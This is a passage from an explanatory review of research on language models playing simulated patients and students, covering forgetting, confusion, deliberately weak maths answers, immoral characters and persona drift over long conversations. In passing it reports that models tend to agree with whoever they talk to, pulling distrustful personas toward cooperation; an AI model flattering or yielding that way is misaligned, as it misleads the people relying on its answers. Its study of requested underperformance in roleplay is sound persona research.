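GPT-4 did worse on perception questions than on information questions on average, and also when it played people with higher education. When it played people with lower education, it did slightly better on perception questions. These comparisons are very uncertain because there were only eight perception questions.

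GPT-4 only ever described the two long summaries as extremely or somewhat easy, while 30% of the human readers called the long and difficult one somewhat or extremely difficult. Ma and colleagues think the model can process a long text without effort and doesn't fully account for the effort a person needs to read it.

GPT-4 was also overconfident on some questions. When asked whether it knew the names of the medications, the diagnosis and the common side effects, it never chose "I don't know", although people occasionally did. When asked what to avoid, it tended to choose "strenuous exercise", while people more often said they didn't know. On one question, though, it chose "I don't know" more often than people, who tended to answer that the summary didn't provide the information.

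This version of GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may do better. But its tendency to treat long texts as easy would make a simulated patient useless for testing whether discharge instructions are too long.

### Imitating difficulty

A model might describe difficulty well without reproducing its effects. Panda (2026) argues in *LLM-Based Visualization Evaluation* that a persona with low literacy does not experience difficulty reading a chart. The model produces responses that resemble descriptions of such difficulty in its training data, including expressions of uncertainty. A real reader's uncertainty comes from the task and affects whether the reader asks for help, gives up or makes a confident mistake.

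Panda also expects stereotypes. Poor chart reading is only weakly related to education, but the training data may link it with little education, so the persona may sound uneducated. The model's errors may also be too coherent and "interestingly wrong" compared with real readers' messier ones, because people who can't read a bar chart rarely write about it, which leaves the model few examples to learn from.

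The argument about missing examples seems weaker for speech than for comprehension. People with basic English write a great deal online, mistakes included, so a model can learn how they sound. But their writing usually doesn't show what they failed to understand. This would explain why a model playing such a person can produce convincing four-word sentences but still respond as if it easily understood a long discharge summary.

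One PatientSim excerpt suggests that models also mix up mental confusion with limited English. A highly confused patient, whose assigned English is intermediate, tells the doctor "no head hurt" and says the legs "don't work good". Intermediate speakers should make only occasional minor mistakes, and confusion alone shouldn't make a fluent speaker's grammar resemble a beginner's. The model may be using broken English as a general sign that something is wrong with the patient.

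Panda expects models to be better at predicting which tasks are harder for people with low literacy than at predicting how much harder they are. If that also applies to patients, a developer could use a simulated patient with low health literacy to find the most confusing of several leaflets, but would need real readers to check whether the best one is clear enough.

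## Whether models can forget, be confused and reason badly on request

The prompt includes the name of our patient's blood pressure pill, so the model playing her can't forget it. The model can only leave the name out, and must do so each time the doctor rephrases the question.

Simulating confusion and poor reasoning raises a similar problem. The model has to give an answer that misses the point of a question it can interpret correctly, or get a sum wrong that it can do. A developer can withhold a drug name by leaving it out of the prompt, but can't remove the model's ability to do arithmetic that way.

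### Three ways to make a patient forget

Suppose her record lists six items: high blood pressure, a stent in a heart artery, an allergy to penicillin, a gallbladder operation in 2016, lisinopril every morning, and a father who died of a heart attack. The developer wants her to forget the operation, the lisinopril and her father's illness. (This example and the replies below are illustrative.)

Kyung and colleagues use the simplest design. They leave the whole history in the prompt and tell the model that the patient forgets. Their instruction names kinds of information but no particular items, so the model chooses what the patient forgets. It might omit an operation in one conversation and a penicillin allergy in the next. A judge that has the record can count how many items the patient gave when the doctor asked, and can detect contradictions, such as denying ever having an operation and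 later giving its exact date. It can't check whether the patient forgot the right things, because the instruction doesn't specify them.

A developer can instead delete the three items from the prompt, so that any mention of a gallbladder is an invention or a lucky guess. But without the operation in its prompt, the model will probably answer "No, no operations", whereas many forgetful people know that something happened and can't say what. The patient it plays also can't recognise the word "lisinopril" when the doctor reads it from a pharmacy list. The model can sometimes infer a deleted item from related facts, too. The prompt still mentions her high blood pressure, and lisinopril is such a common treatment that the model might well guess the name.

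Deleting information from the prompt works better when the patient never knew it. *VeriSim* leaves the diagnosis out of the patient's prompt, while *PatientSim* includes it and instructs the model not to reveal it.

Finally, the developer can keep all six items and mark each one as remembered, vague or forgotten. The entry for lisinopril might read "forgotten, but knows it is a small white pill for blood pressure". The judge can then use these labels to count the forgotten items that she reveals and the remembered ones that she fails to recall. She can still reveal forgotten facts because they remain in the prompt. A good score is also weaker evidence of what the model knows about forgetful people, because the developer has decided what she forgets.

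| Design | Likely reply about operations | What a judge can check |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to forget | "Something with my stomach, I think" | How much she forgets, and whether she contradicts herself |
| Delete the items | "No, no operations" | Whether she invents anything to fill the gap |
| Mark the items | "They took something out, I don't know what" | Each item separately, against the key |

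In all three designs, the judge has evidence about an item only if the doctor asks about it. If a patient never mentions her father's heart attack, she may have forgotten it, or the doctor may never have asked about her family.

Marking the items seems clearly the best way to score. PatientSim's design is the hardest of the three to score, especially for a judge that doesn't get the record separately.

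### PatientSim's scores for recall and confusion

The table gives average scores out of 4. Judging from the fractions in the scores, each model played 49 patients with high recall and 51 with low recall, but only about eight who were highly confused.

| Model | High recall | Low recall | Highly confused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 3.98 | 3.59 | 3.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.00 | 3.57 | 4.00 |
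| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.98 | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.98 | 3.31 | 3.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.00 | 3.25 | 4.00 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.00 | 3.25 | 3.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 70B | 3.94 | 2.92 | 2.50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.98 | 2.67 | 3.50 |

To play a patient with high recall, a model has to report what the prompt contains, which these models do anyway. If the group sizes are right, the eight models lost a total of only seven points in 392 conversations.

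Low recall is harder for every model, but none failed at it as badly as the Qwen models failed at distrust. Model size again explains little, since the 8B Llama did better than the 70B Llama of the same version.

The DeepSeek model's scores are the most informative because DeepSeek made the model by training Llama 3.3 70B further on answers written by R1, its reasoning model. It scores 2.92 for low recall, compared with 3.57 for the original Llama, and 2.50 for confusion, compared with 4.00. Kyung and colleagues note that playing forgetful and confused patients often requires avoiding a clear answer, and they suspect that training models to give accurate, helpful answers makes this harder. The comparison with Llama 3.3 fits this explanation. The results for distrustful patients fit it less well, because both models scored a perfect 4.00, so the damage from the extra training was fairly specific.

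When Llama 3.3 played the patient, doctors didn't have to ask forgetful patients more questions, although Kyung and colleagues had expected they would. The model doctor took 13.4 turns on average with low-recall patients and 14.4 with high-recall ones, and the human doctors took about 18 with both. The model doctor's list of diagnoses included the right one for 61% of low-recall patients and 68% of high-recall patients. The human doctors were right for 76% and 77%.

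Kyung and colleagues explain the diagnoses by saying that current symptoms are often enough to make them. This is plausible, because the low-recall instruction covers only medical history, medication and devices. Our patient may forget her stent and still describe her chest pain clearly. But the numbers would be the same if the patients forgot less than they should, so the diagnoses can't confirm the acting here, although they did for overly positive patients.

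### A confused patient who recovers

PatientSim's prompt calls for confused patients to become clearer in three phases as the doctor reassures them, with a noticeable change every four or five turns. In the first phase, the patient gives unrelated answers, keeps returning to one pain whatever the question, and may remember only what happened before an event such as a fall. In the second, her answers are somewhat off-topic, but she can return to the point if the doctor prompts her gently. In the third, she answers normally.

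The prompt contains all three phases from the beginning, so the model has to track how long the conversation has lasted and judge whether the doctor has been reassuring. If it follows the schedule, the patient is back to normal after eight to ten turns. Conversations between confused patients and the model doctor averaged 16.6 turns, so a model that follows the schedule would play an ordinary patient for 40% or more of an average conversation. This may be why the model doctor still got about five of the eight diagnoses right and the human doctors about seven.

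Seven of the eight models scored higher for confusion than for low recall. One likely reason is that confusion is easier to show. A patient who answers a question about breathing with a complaint about her leg is obviously confused, while a patient who forgets an operation only leaves something out.

Confusion also hides the other traits, so PatientSim has only one confused persona. The table gives the scores of patients played by Llama 3.3 before and after Kyung and colleagues made them highly confused, with their other settings unchanged.

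| Trait | Normal | Highly confused |
|---|---|---|
| Personality | 3.90 | 3.62 |
| Language | 3.42 | 3.17 |
| Recall | 3.79 | 3.44 |

The drop for personality is partly due to the prompt, which includes a general guideline to put confusion before personality when confusion is high. A model that plays an impatient persona as less impatient when dazed therefore loses points even though it followed its instructions.

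The same guideline requires the model to maintain the language level, so the lower language score is harder to justify. Either the model's English changed, or the judge scored confusion as poor English.

### What physicians found in GPAgentBench

*GPAgentBench-2K*, a benchmark for AI general practitioners, adapts PatientSim's personas, replacing the two levels of confusion with three levels of disorientation. GPT-4o mini plays the patients, a reasonable choice because it had the best low-recall score in PatientSim.

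The two physicians who audited 32 of its dialogues gave high ratings for factual consistency, clinical realism and adherence to the persona, and agreed strongly with each other. This is encouraging, especially because checking factual consistency requires comparing what the patient said with the case.

The audit is too small to show much about forgetting, though. The persona settings allow 108 combinations. The rating for persona adherence covers all of a patient's traits together, so a dialogue in which the patient is convincingly anxious but remembers too much could still get a good rating. Conversations in this benchmark also last at most ten turns, so the model has few chances to reveal something it should have forgotten. The physicians who rated DischargeBench's patients did score recall separately, and rated it highly.

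### Checking each reply against the record

*VeriSim* checks a forgetful patient's replies before the doctor sees them. Its patients can have six kinds of communication problem, including poor memory, low health literacy and emotional distress, each with a severity from 0 to 4. In the main experiment, every patient has two of them at levels 1 to 3, and Llama 3.1 70B writes the replies.

The same model then acts as a checker, with access to the diagnosis and the patient's full record. It splits a reply into single medical claims. For each claim, software retrieves the five closest entries from a database of medical terms, which also includes facts such as what a drug treats. The checker compares these entries with the record and decides whether the claim fairly paraphrases something in the record. For a patient who takes blood pressure medication and has no diabetes, "I take my blood pressure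 pill" passes and "I take my diabetes pill" fails. If any claim fails, the model rewrites the reply, up to twice.

The checker is also given the patient's problems, so it can reject an omission that those problems don't explain. For example, a patient may deny a symptom in her record only if she has a bad memory. This is close to the answer key that PatientSim lacks, although it works by severity level and doesn't specify which items she has forgotten.

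Without a checker, the simulated patients invented symptoms in 24.2% of responses. A checker that used only a prompt, without the database, reduced this to 17.8%, and the full system reduced it to 6.7%. Realism fell slightly, from 4.18 to 4.05 out of 5. A physician and a nurse also gave average ratings of 4.10 and 4.05 out of 5 for how well the patients showed their assigned problems.

The lower rate of invention helps when testing diagnostic systems, but it is less clearly an improvement when the model plays someone with a bad memory. Memory research cited in *VeriSim* found that real patients merge separate illnesses and recall events that never happened. VeriSim's simulated patients can be vague about a date, but the check would probably reject a false memory of a second heart attack.

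VeriSim's patients lowered the diagnostic accuracy of seven doctor models by 15 to 25 percentage points and made conversations 34% to 55% longer. PatientSim's forgetful patients had almost no such effect, probably because VeriSim's patients also forget details of their current illness. Asked when the pain began, a patient who would have said "three days ago, Tuesday morning" may say "maybe last week?" Each VeriSim patient also has a second problem, and a single problem lowered accuracy by only 9.7 points.

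### Playing someone who is bad at maths

Some early evidence suggested that models can perform below their ability. In *Large Language Models Are Able to Downplay Their Cognitive Abilities to Fit the Persona They Simulate* (2024), Milička and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play children aged one to six and answer questions that test whether a child understands that another person can believe something false. Older simulated children gave more correct answers and used more complex language, as real children do. GPT-4 followed real development more closely than GPT-3.5, but was too accurate in some conditions.

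Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, tested models on 100 school-level maths word problems. Each model played a strong student and a weak one. A one-sentence description of the student made no difference to the answers, so the final prompt describes at length a weak student who makes careless errors, lacks confidence, counts on fingers and gets frustrated, and includes an explicit instruction to make realistic mistakes.

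In one example, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The weak student counts on fingers, first gets 8 for Shawna's age, corrects it to 9, then adds five nines and gets 44 instead of 45.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers. In the third column of results, the prompt includes an example of a weak student's answer. In the last column, the model reviews its first answer and revises it to fit the persona better.

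| Model | No persona | Weak student | With an example | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.0 | 46.3 | 62.0 | 46.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.6 | 79.3 | 68.6 | 49.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0 | 74.0 | 93.3 | 27.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.7 | 75.0 | 68.6 | 75.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96.6 | 92.0 | 92.7 | 90.7 |
| GPT-4o | 97.6 | 79.3 | 88.0 | 74.0 |
| o1 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

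Senthil Kumar and colleagues conclude that all the models struggle with this, and write that most lost less than 5% accuracy with the basic prompt. But in their results, only three of the seven models lost that little, and the other four lost between 12 and 29 percentage points.

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, clearly failed to play a weak student, giving the right answer 99% of the time. It did change how it sounded. GPT-4o rated the contrast between each model's strong and weak students from 1 to 3, and o1 averaged 2.7. Its weak student hesitates and makes mistakes, then notices and corrects them. Senthil Kumar and colleagues suggest that models learn in training to check their work, and that a deliberate mistake triggers the same habit.

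The effect is also fragile. When the prompt also specified the weak student's race, Claude's accuracy rose from 74% to between 88% and 90%. After revision, adding race raised it from 27% to between 88% and 91%. The student's maths ability was described the same way, so the second trait seems to have weakened the effect of the first. Our patient has at least three traits, and testing each one alone could overstate how well a model plays her.

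Senthil Kumar and colleagues say they aimed to test whether models follow instructions, not to simulate real students, so their prompt sets no target for how many answers a weak student should get right. Claude's 27% is the largest change, but it might be too low for a student who is merely below average.

### Falling for trick questions

A November 2026 study by Weatherhead and colleagues, which also tested numbers against words in persona prompts, compared models with real people on cognitive reflection. This is the tendency to stop and revise the first answer that comes to mind. One question is about the volume of dirt, in cubic feet, inside a hole that measures 3 feet in every direction. People often multiply the three lengths and answer 27, but a hole contains no dirt, so the correct answer is zero.

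These questions are a good test of whether a model can play someone less able, because people make specific mistakes on them. A persona with low reflection should answer 27. If it answers 14, it has made a mistake that people rarely make, but you can't tell this from its total score.

The human sample was 473 adults from the UK and the US. They took two reflection tests of four questions each, one published (CRT-2) and one newly assembled. They also completed questionnaires on the Big Five traits and on Need for Cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and wrote what they would do in two situations, including one where a social media video contradicts medical advice about a medication.

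Personas then took the same tests in seven runs with four models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was used for four runs, one for each combination of persona source (real participants or synthetic profiles) and trait format (numbers or words). Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro were used for one run each, with synthetic profiles and traits given as numbers. Each run had 471 personas, whose prompts gave their demographics, questionnaire traits and a reflection level from 0 to 4.

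Weatherhead and colleagues compared the personas with people in five ways.

| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Marginal fidelity | The spread of scores among personas and among people |
| Calibration fidelity | Each persona's score and the level in its prompt |
| Association fidelity | How strongly the traits correlate with each other |
| Error-type fidelity | The shares of correct, tempting and other wrong answers |
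| Transfer fidelity | How well the traits predict decisions in the two situations |

For calibration, they fit a straight line through the personas' scores:

yᵢ = α + βxᵢ + εᵢ

Here xᵢ is the level of a trait in persona i's prompt, yᵢ is the persona's test score, and εᵢ is what the line doesn't explain. R² is the share of the variation in y that the line explains, so it is 1 if the prompt completely determines the score and 0 if it has no linear effect.

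The models did well on the questionnaires, with R² between 0.79 and 0.96 for the Big Five traits and between 0.74 and 0.93 for Need for Cognition. Most of the correlations between these traits also matched those in people.

The models did poorly at matching personas' assigned levels on the reflection tests, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worst. Every persona in its four runs got full marks on both tests, even though many were supposed to be unreflective. Because all 15,072 answers were correct, the scores don't vary and R² can't be calculated.

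In the other three runs, between 49% and 85% of personas got full marks, compared with under 10% of people. The comparison is cleanest on the new test, where 8% of people got full marks. Many participants had already seen CRT-2 questions online, so Weatherhead and colleagues lowered their scores slightly to estimate how they would have done if they hadn't. This correction alone may have pushed some people just below full marks.

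### How Claude Sonnet 5 came closer

On CRT-2, Claude Sonnet 5 gave the tempting wrong answer 33.3% of the time, the same rate as people after the correction for familiarity. On both tests, the questions it fell for most and least often were the same as for people. Judged only by these averages, the simulation would seem to have worked.

| | People | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tempting wrong answers, CRT-2 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
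| Tempting wrong answers, new test | 41.1% | 25.5% |
| Personas or people with 2 or 3 out of 4, CRT-2 | 73% | 20% |
| Correlation between the two tests | 0.36 | 0.88 |

The mistakes were spread unrealistically across personas. About half the personas got everything right and most of the rest got 0 or 1, whereas most people fall for some questions and see through others. A persona's score on one test also almost determined its score on the other, while people who do well on one often do only moderately on the other. The model seems to infer from the prompt whether a persona falls for trick questions, and then to answer all of them accordingly.

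How often a model makes these mistakes depends a great deal on whether thinking (the reasoning a model writes before its answer) is on. Weatherhead and colleagues tested more models on the eight questions, using 150 personas, with thinking on and off. Sonnet 5 gave the tempting answer 17.3% of the time with thinking on and 2.3% with it off. DeepSeek V4-Pro gave it 12.7% of the time with thinking on and 1.1% with it off. o1's results would suggest the opposite. Perhaps a model needs the extra reasoning to work out which wrong answer its persona would find tempting, and without it just answers the question.

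Thinking alone is not enough, since GPT-5.6 Sol gave one tempting answer in 2,400 across runs with high reasoning effort and runs with none. Claude Fable 5 came closest to people in this smaller test, with 32.0% on CRT-2 and 40.3% on the new test. It didn't take the full set of tests, and Sonnet 5's results show that a realistic average can hide an unrealistic spread.

Sonnet 4.6 can sometimes make these mistakes too. In a separate check with 100 personas at the two lowest reflection levels, Weatherhead and colleagues told the model that plausible wrong answers were correct role performance, not errors. The model then gave tempting wrong answers 10.2% of the time, and half of the personas gave at least one. Apparently, the model had not interpreted a low reflection level as allowing wrong answers. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, made no difference.

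### Too careful in practice

Personas and people also differed outside puzzles, in their written decisions. Three language models coded each response for 15 behaviours, and in every run, 8 to 11 of these behaviours were at least 20 percentage points more common among personas than among people. For example, 30% of people said they would consult regulators, journals or official guidance about the medication, compared with 70% to 92% of personas.

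The reflection level did have some effect here, even for Sonnet 4.6. Personas with a higher level consulted official sources more often in all seven runs, as more reflective people do. But even personas at the lowest level did so in 57% to 78% of responses, while people never exceeded 34% at any level.

Some of the effects also look like stereotypes. Among real people, those who were more reflective were more likely to ask friends or family about the medication. In five of the seven runs, personas with a higher reflection level were less likely to do so, which may come from the idea that thoughtful people rely on official sources instead.

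Weatherhead and colleagues conclude that developers mostly need to make the models show behaviours less often, to match the human rate, since the models rarely underproduced common ones. But the models did underproduce a rarer behaviour that matters a lot for simulated patients. About 16% of people would delay or refuse the medication because of the video, without doubting it or saying what would change their mind. No more than 1.1% of personas did this in any run, so a doctor who practised only with these models would hardly ever meet such a patient.

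## How assistant training and long conversations pull models out of character

A patient who refuses her medication because of a video, is rude to the doctor, or can't say when the pain began behaves in almost the opposite way to a trained assistant. The obvious explanation for models falling out of character in these roles is that their training interferes. Training for harmlessness would make hostility hard to play, training for helpfulness would make a model volunteer too much, and training for accuracy would make it avoid mistakes.

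Kyung and colleagues suspect this but don't test it. PatientSim isn't well suited to testing it, because most of its eight models differ in developer, size and training data at once. A better test compares the same model before and after the training in question.

### Playing immoral characters

Jun and colleagues made such a comparison in the study that found little benefit from well-known character names. GPT-4o rated the moral values in each of their 211 character profiles from 1 to 10, and they counted the 105 characters rated 5 or lower as immoral. Five open models played the characters on two benchmarks, PersonaGym and CoSER. PersonaGym uses single interview questions and scores out of 5. In CoSER, three characters act out an 18-turn scene, and GPT-4o scores how human the characters seem, how well they fit their profiles and how good the story is.

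Immoral characters scored lower with every model, by 0.20 to 0.35 points on PersonaGym and by 5.9 to 9.2 points on CoSER, where average scores ranged from 19 to 45. The PersonaGym gap is a little hard to interpret because one of the benchmark's five criteria is toxicity control, and a convincing villain might lose points on it. CoSER has no such criterion, and its gap is proportionally larger.

To test whether the immoral profiles were harder to play for some reason other than their morality, Jun and colleagues rewrote moral characters as immoral ones and vice versa, keeping only their personal attributes the same. The table gives the change in CoSER score.

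| Model | Moral rewritten as immoral | Immoral rewritten as moral |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | −22.17 | +3.47 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −19.89 | +1.79 |

The scores moved with the moral content, as the explanation predicts. But rewriting in one direction changed them much more than rewriting in the other, so rewriting itself probably lowers scores, perhaps because a villain's motives fit badly with what is left of a kind person's profile. If it lowers them equally in both directions, it accounts for about 9 points with either model, and immorality accounts for about 13 points with Qwen and 11 with DeepSeek, still more than the original gap.

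The evidence about training comes from two versions of OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model. The earlier version was trained with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The later version was also trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely.

| CoSER score | Moral, before DPO | Immoral, before DPO | Moral, after DPO | Immoral, after DPO |
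|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeming human | 10.78 | 6.02 | 13.53 | 6.32 |
| Fitting the profile | 15.88 | 13.44 | 16.67 | 7.01 |
| Story quality | 32.45 | 26.66 | 46.08 | 39.95 |
| Average | 19.70 | 15.37 | 25.42 | 17.79 |

DPO widened the average gap between moral and immoral characters from 4.3 to 7.6 points. (Jun and colleagues give the first figure as 4.53, but their averages differ by 4.33.) The average for immoral characters still rose, because the stories got much better. But these characters' fit to the profile, the closest of the three scores to persona fidelity, fell by almost half, while it rose slightly for moral characters. A further stage of training improved the scores somewhat but didn't close the gap.

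This is much stronger evidence than a comparison between unrelated models. GPT-4o, the judge, has also had assistant training and may score villains lower, but it scored both versions, so this bias can't easily explain why fidelity fell. However, the result comes from a single model. Immoral characters also scored lower before DPO, and Jun and colleagues didn't test the base model, so preference training seems to worsen the problem but not to be its only cause.

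Scores fell most when the immoral part of a profile was the character's goals or morality, and held up fairly well when it was personality traits. This may be why some models play a difficult patient as curt but still answer every question. A model can be curt by changing only how it speaks, but to refuse to cooperate it has to play a character with a goal the doctor doesn't share.

Jun and colleagues also propose a remedy that needs no training, although it does need access to the model's internal scores for each possible next token. The model computes these scores twice, once with the full profile and once with a version that lacks the immoral parts, and then exaggerates the difference:

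z = z_full + α (z_full − z_clean)

With α set to 1, the fidelity score for immoral characters rose from 15.78 to 24.38 with Mistral Small and from 6.39 to 14.38 with Qwen3 8B. These models apparently already had much of the ability needed to play a villain, but ordinary generation suppressed it.

### Saying too much

Our patient is anxious, vague and forgetful but not immoral, so these results may not apply to her. She is more likely to say too much. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) identifies oversharing and too little variety as the most common problems with simulated patients. *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) notes that PatientSim's patients often give enough detail for a diagnosis. Its version of the prompt tells them to be less specific about the symptom's location, feel, duration and onset, and about what makes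 it better or worse. Verbose patients may cover the gaps with long, mostly irrelevant talk. Clinicians found the vaguer patients more realistic, so a prompt can correct at least some of the oversharing.

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* links the habit to instruction tuning. In one of its tests, a traveller has a private list of about ten wishes for a trip, and the other speaker opens by asking how the day is going. The human traveller and a base model both reply that they are fine. The instruction-tuned model says it is good and immediately asks for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. Instruction-tuned models expressed 2.8 to 6.6 wishes per message on average, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models. Part of this difference comes from how the wishes were counted, since instruction-tuned models tend to copy the list's wording,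 which makes their wishes easier to spot.

### Many voices or one

The same paper argues that researchers should simulate people with base models. The text a base model learns from comes from a great many people, so its prediction of the next message is a mixture:

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

In effect, a language model uses the conversation so far to infer who might be writing, including their personality, beliefs and goals, and then predicts what that person would say next. Instruction tuning is meant to produce one consistent assistant, so the inferred personality hardly depends on the conversation any more. A persona prompt then has to counteract that assistant's personality.

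Researchers compared base and instruction-tuned versions of seven open models on five collections of conversations, including Reddit threads and chats with AI assistants. Each model continued the conversation as the human. MAUVE measures how closely two sets of text match, and a score of 1 means they are indistinguishable. Base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 on three of the collections. The instruction-tuned versions scored substantially lower, and their replies were less varied.

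The base models' advantage was smaller for the order in which people ask, answer and inform. On a scale where 0 means two distributions are identical, Mistral's 24B base model differed from people by 0.330 over three turns, and its instruction-tuned version by 0.346. With Qwen2.5 14B, the instruction-tuned version was slightly closer to people. The closest match, 0.280, came from pairing a base model, which writes several candidate replies, with an instruction-tuned model, which picks one without changing it.

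These tests show which models sound like people in general, but not which would better play an anxious woman who has forgotten her gallbladder operation, because the instruction-tuned models received only a short instruction to continue as the user. Base models also don't reliably follow a list of behaviours. The usual method is to have them continue a long life story or samples of the person's speech, which is harder to control when a teacher needs a patient with exactly three traits.

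According to the paper, base models have trouble "unknowing" what they know, as assistant-trained models do, although base models do reproduce some typical human errors. Assistant training therefore can't be the whole reason models got full marks on reasoning tests when playing unreflective people. The researchers are exploring a pair of models in which the second estimates how likely someone with the persona's background is to know a fact, allows the fact with that probability and otherwise blocks it, but they report no results yet.

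### Training a model to be the user

Another option is to train a base model for the human side of the conversation. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, built UserLM by training Llama 3 8B on about 344,000 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. GPT-4o summarised what each person wanted, and UserLM learned to produce the person's next message from this summary and the conversation so far. It also learned when to end the conversation.

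One test of simulated users resembles the problem of playing someone ignorant. The simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. A real user who needed help wouldn't know it. GPT-4o, prompted to play the user, avoided giving an answer in only 39% of cases, compared with 80% for GPT-4o mini and 94% for UserLM. The prompted models also almost never ended a conversation at the right point.

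In Naous and colleagues' comparison, being a better assistant didn't reliably make a model a better simulator. GPT-4o is ahead of GPT-4o mini on three of the six measures and behind on the other three, and the same is true of the two Llama assistants, sometimes by tiny margins. These results don't support the paper's stronger conclusion that better assistants make worse simulators, but they are still a useful warning for anyone who picks a simulator by its general benchmark scores.

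Starting from a base model worked better than starting from an instruction-tuned one, but the base model needed the extra training. Perplexity is lower when a model finds real users' messages more predictable. On conversations not used in training, UserLM's perplexity was 7.4, compared with 36.3 for the ordinary Llama assistant and 40.9 for the base model without the extra training. This result is in tension with the case for using base models as they are, although differences in how the two papers present the conversation to the model may explain it.

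In maths and coding tasks, GPT-4o's score as the assistant fell from 74.6 when GPT-4o also played the user to 57.4 when UserLM did. Naous and colleagues attribute the drop to more realistic conversations, but some of it may have occurred because UserLM covered somewhat less of the required information and often added demands that weren't part of the task, such as a name for the function. They had no human users on the same tasks for comparison. UserLM also imitates a general ChatGPT user, and they leave versions for particular groups to future work, so it can't yet replace a prompted model for our patient.

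### Persona drift turn by turn

A model can also start in character and later stop playing it. In a well-known example, simulated patients with depression may suddenly become cheerful after a few kind words from the therapist. PatientSim would not show at what point this happens, because its judge gives one score for the whole conversation.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* reviews possible causes of drift. As a conversation grows, the persona's description makes up less of the text the model works from, and the model may give it less attention. One earlier study found that models followed their instructions much less closely within eight rounds. Models also tend to agree with whoever they are talking to, which would pull a distrustful or inattentive persona towards ordinary, cooperative behaviour. This tendency would make drift partly another effect of assistant training.

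To measure drift, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, define three scores. All rely on a judge model J, an instruction-tuned Llama with 70 billion parameters, which returns 1 if two texts are consistent and 0 if they aren't. For a persona description P and replies r₁ to r_T, the scores are:

prompt-to-line = (1/T) Σₜ J(P, rₜ)

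line-to-line = (1/(T − 1)) Σₜ₌₂ minᵢ₍ᵢ<ₜ₎ J(rᵢ, rₜ)

Q&A = (1/(TK)) Σₜ Σₖ J(aₖ, âₜ,ₖ)

Prompt-to-line is the share of replies that fit the persona's description. Line-to-line is the share that contradict no earlier reply, because each reply gets its minimum score against the earlier ones, which is 0 if it contradicts any of them. For Q&A, a model writes K questions about the persona, and the judge compares the answer implied by the description (aₖ) with the answer implied by the conversation up to turn t (âₜ,ₖ).

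If our patient first says that she takes no medicine, and later that she takes lisinopril every morning, the second reply gets a 0 for line-to-line because it contradicts the first. It probably also gets a 0 for prompt-to-line because she isn't supposed to remember the name. But people with bad memories do contradict themselves, so a good performance could get a low line-to-line score. A model can also score well on line-to-line while straying from its persona. When Google's small Gemma 2 model played patients in therapy, 98% of its replies were consistent with what it had said before, but only 67% fitted the description.

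These averages cover a whole conversation, so a developer who wants to see drift has to look at the judgments turn by turn or compare early turns with late ones.

### Students with ADHD

Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, followed students simulated by five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1. The prompts gave each student a low, moderate or high level of ADHD-related behaviour, such as losing focus and acting on impulse. The students filled in an ADHD questionnaire, and three judge models that hadn't seen the prompts rated their behaviour using the observer version. Both versions are scored from 0 to 36.

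In the first experiment, each student described a school day once, with no conversation. Students with high-level traits rated themselves 30.2 on average (standard deviation 1.8), while those with moderate traits averaged 18.0 (standard deviation 5.0). The observers' ratings also varied more for moderate students. These figures combine different models and prompt wordings, so part of the spread may come from differences in how models interpret "moderate". A developer who changes models would have that problem too. If our patient were only slightly anxious, she would probably vary more from one simulation to the next than a terrified patient would.

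When told only to play a student, with no assigned ADHD level, the models rated themselves 18.2, a score that indicates moderate traits, but the observers gave their descriptions 4.4. The questionnaire and the observers' ratings therefore measured quite different things even before any drift.

In the second experiment, students talked to a friend about their school day for nine turns. Every three turns, they filled in the questionnaire in a separate copy of the conversation, so their answers couldn't influence what they said next. The table shows the change from the first questionnaire to the last.

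| Trait level | Self-report, free chat | Observed behaviour, free chat |
|---|---|---|
| High | +0.1 | −4.0 |
| Moderate | −0.3 | −2.8 |
| Low | +0.4 | +0.1 |

The students with high or moderate traits kept describing themselves as inattentive while behaving less and less that way. A developer who checks a persona only by asking it about itself would have missed the drift.

Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues then replaced the friend with nine fixed prompts about lectures, group work and homework. This cut the observed drift for high-level students by 97%, from 4.0 points to 0.1. They suggest that the fixed prompts may mainly have improved the measurement. An open chat may move on to subjects where attention doesn't come up, so observers can't rate it, while the fixed prompts keep bringing it up. If so, the model never lost the persona in the open chat.

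A medical consultation is somewhere between the two. A doctor who keeps asking about past illnesses gives our patient regular chances to show her poor recall, so it may hold up better than it would in small talk. Her basic English should show in every reply, whatever the subject, so if it improves after ten minutes, the reason can't be a lack of chances to show it.

### Reminders

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* tests whether reminders help, using similar students in longer conversations. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B each played students with high and moderate traits, in 1,200 conversations of 28 messages. The same four models also rated the student's latest behaviour from 0 to 54 after every four messages.

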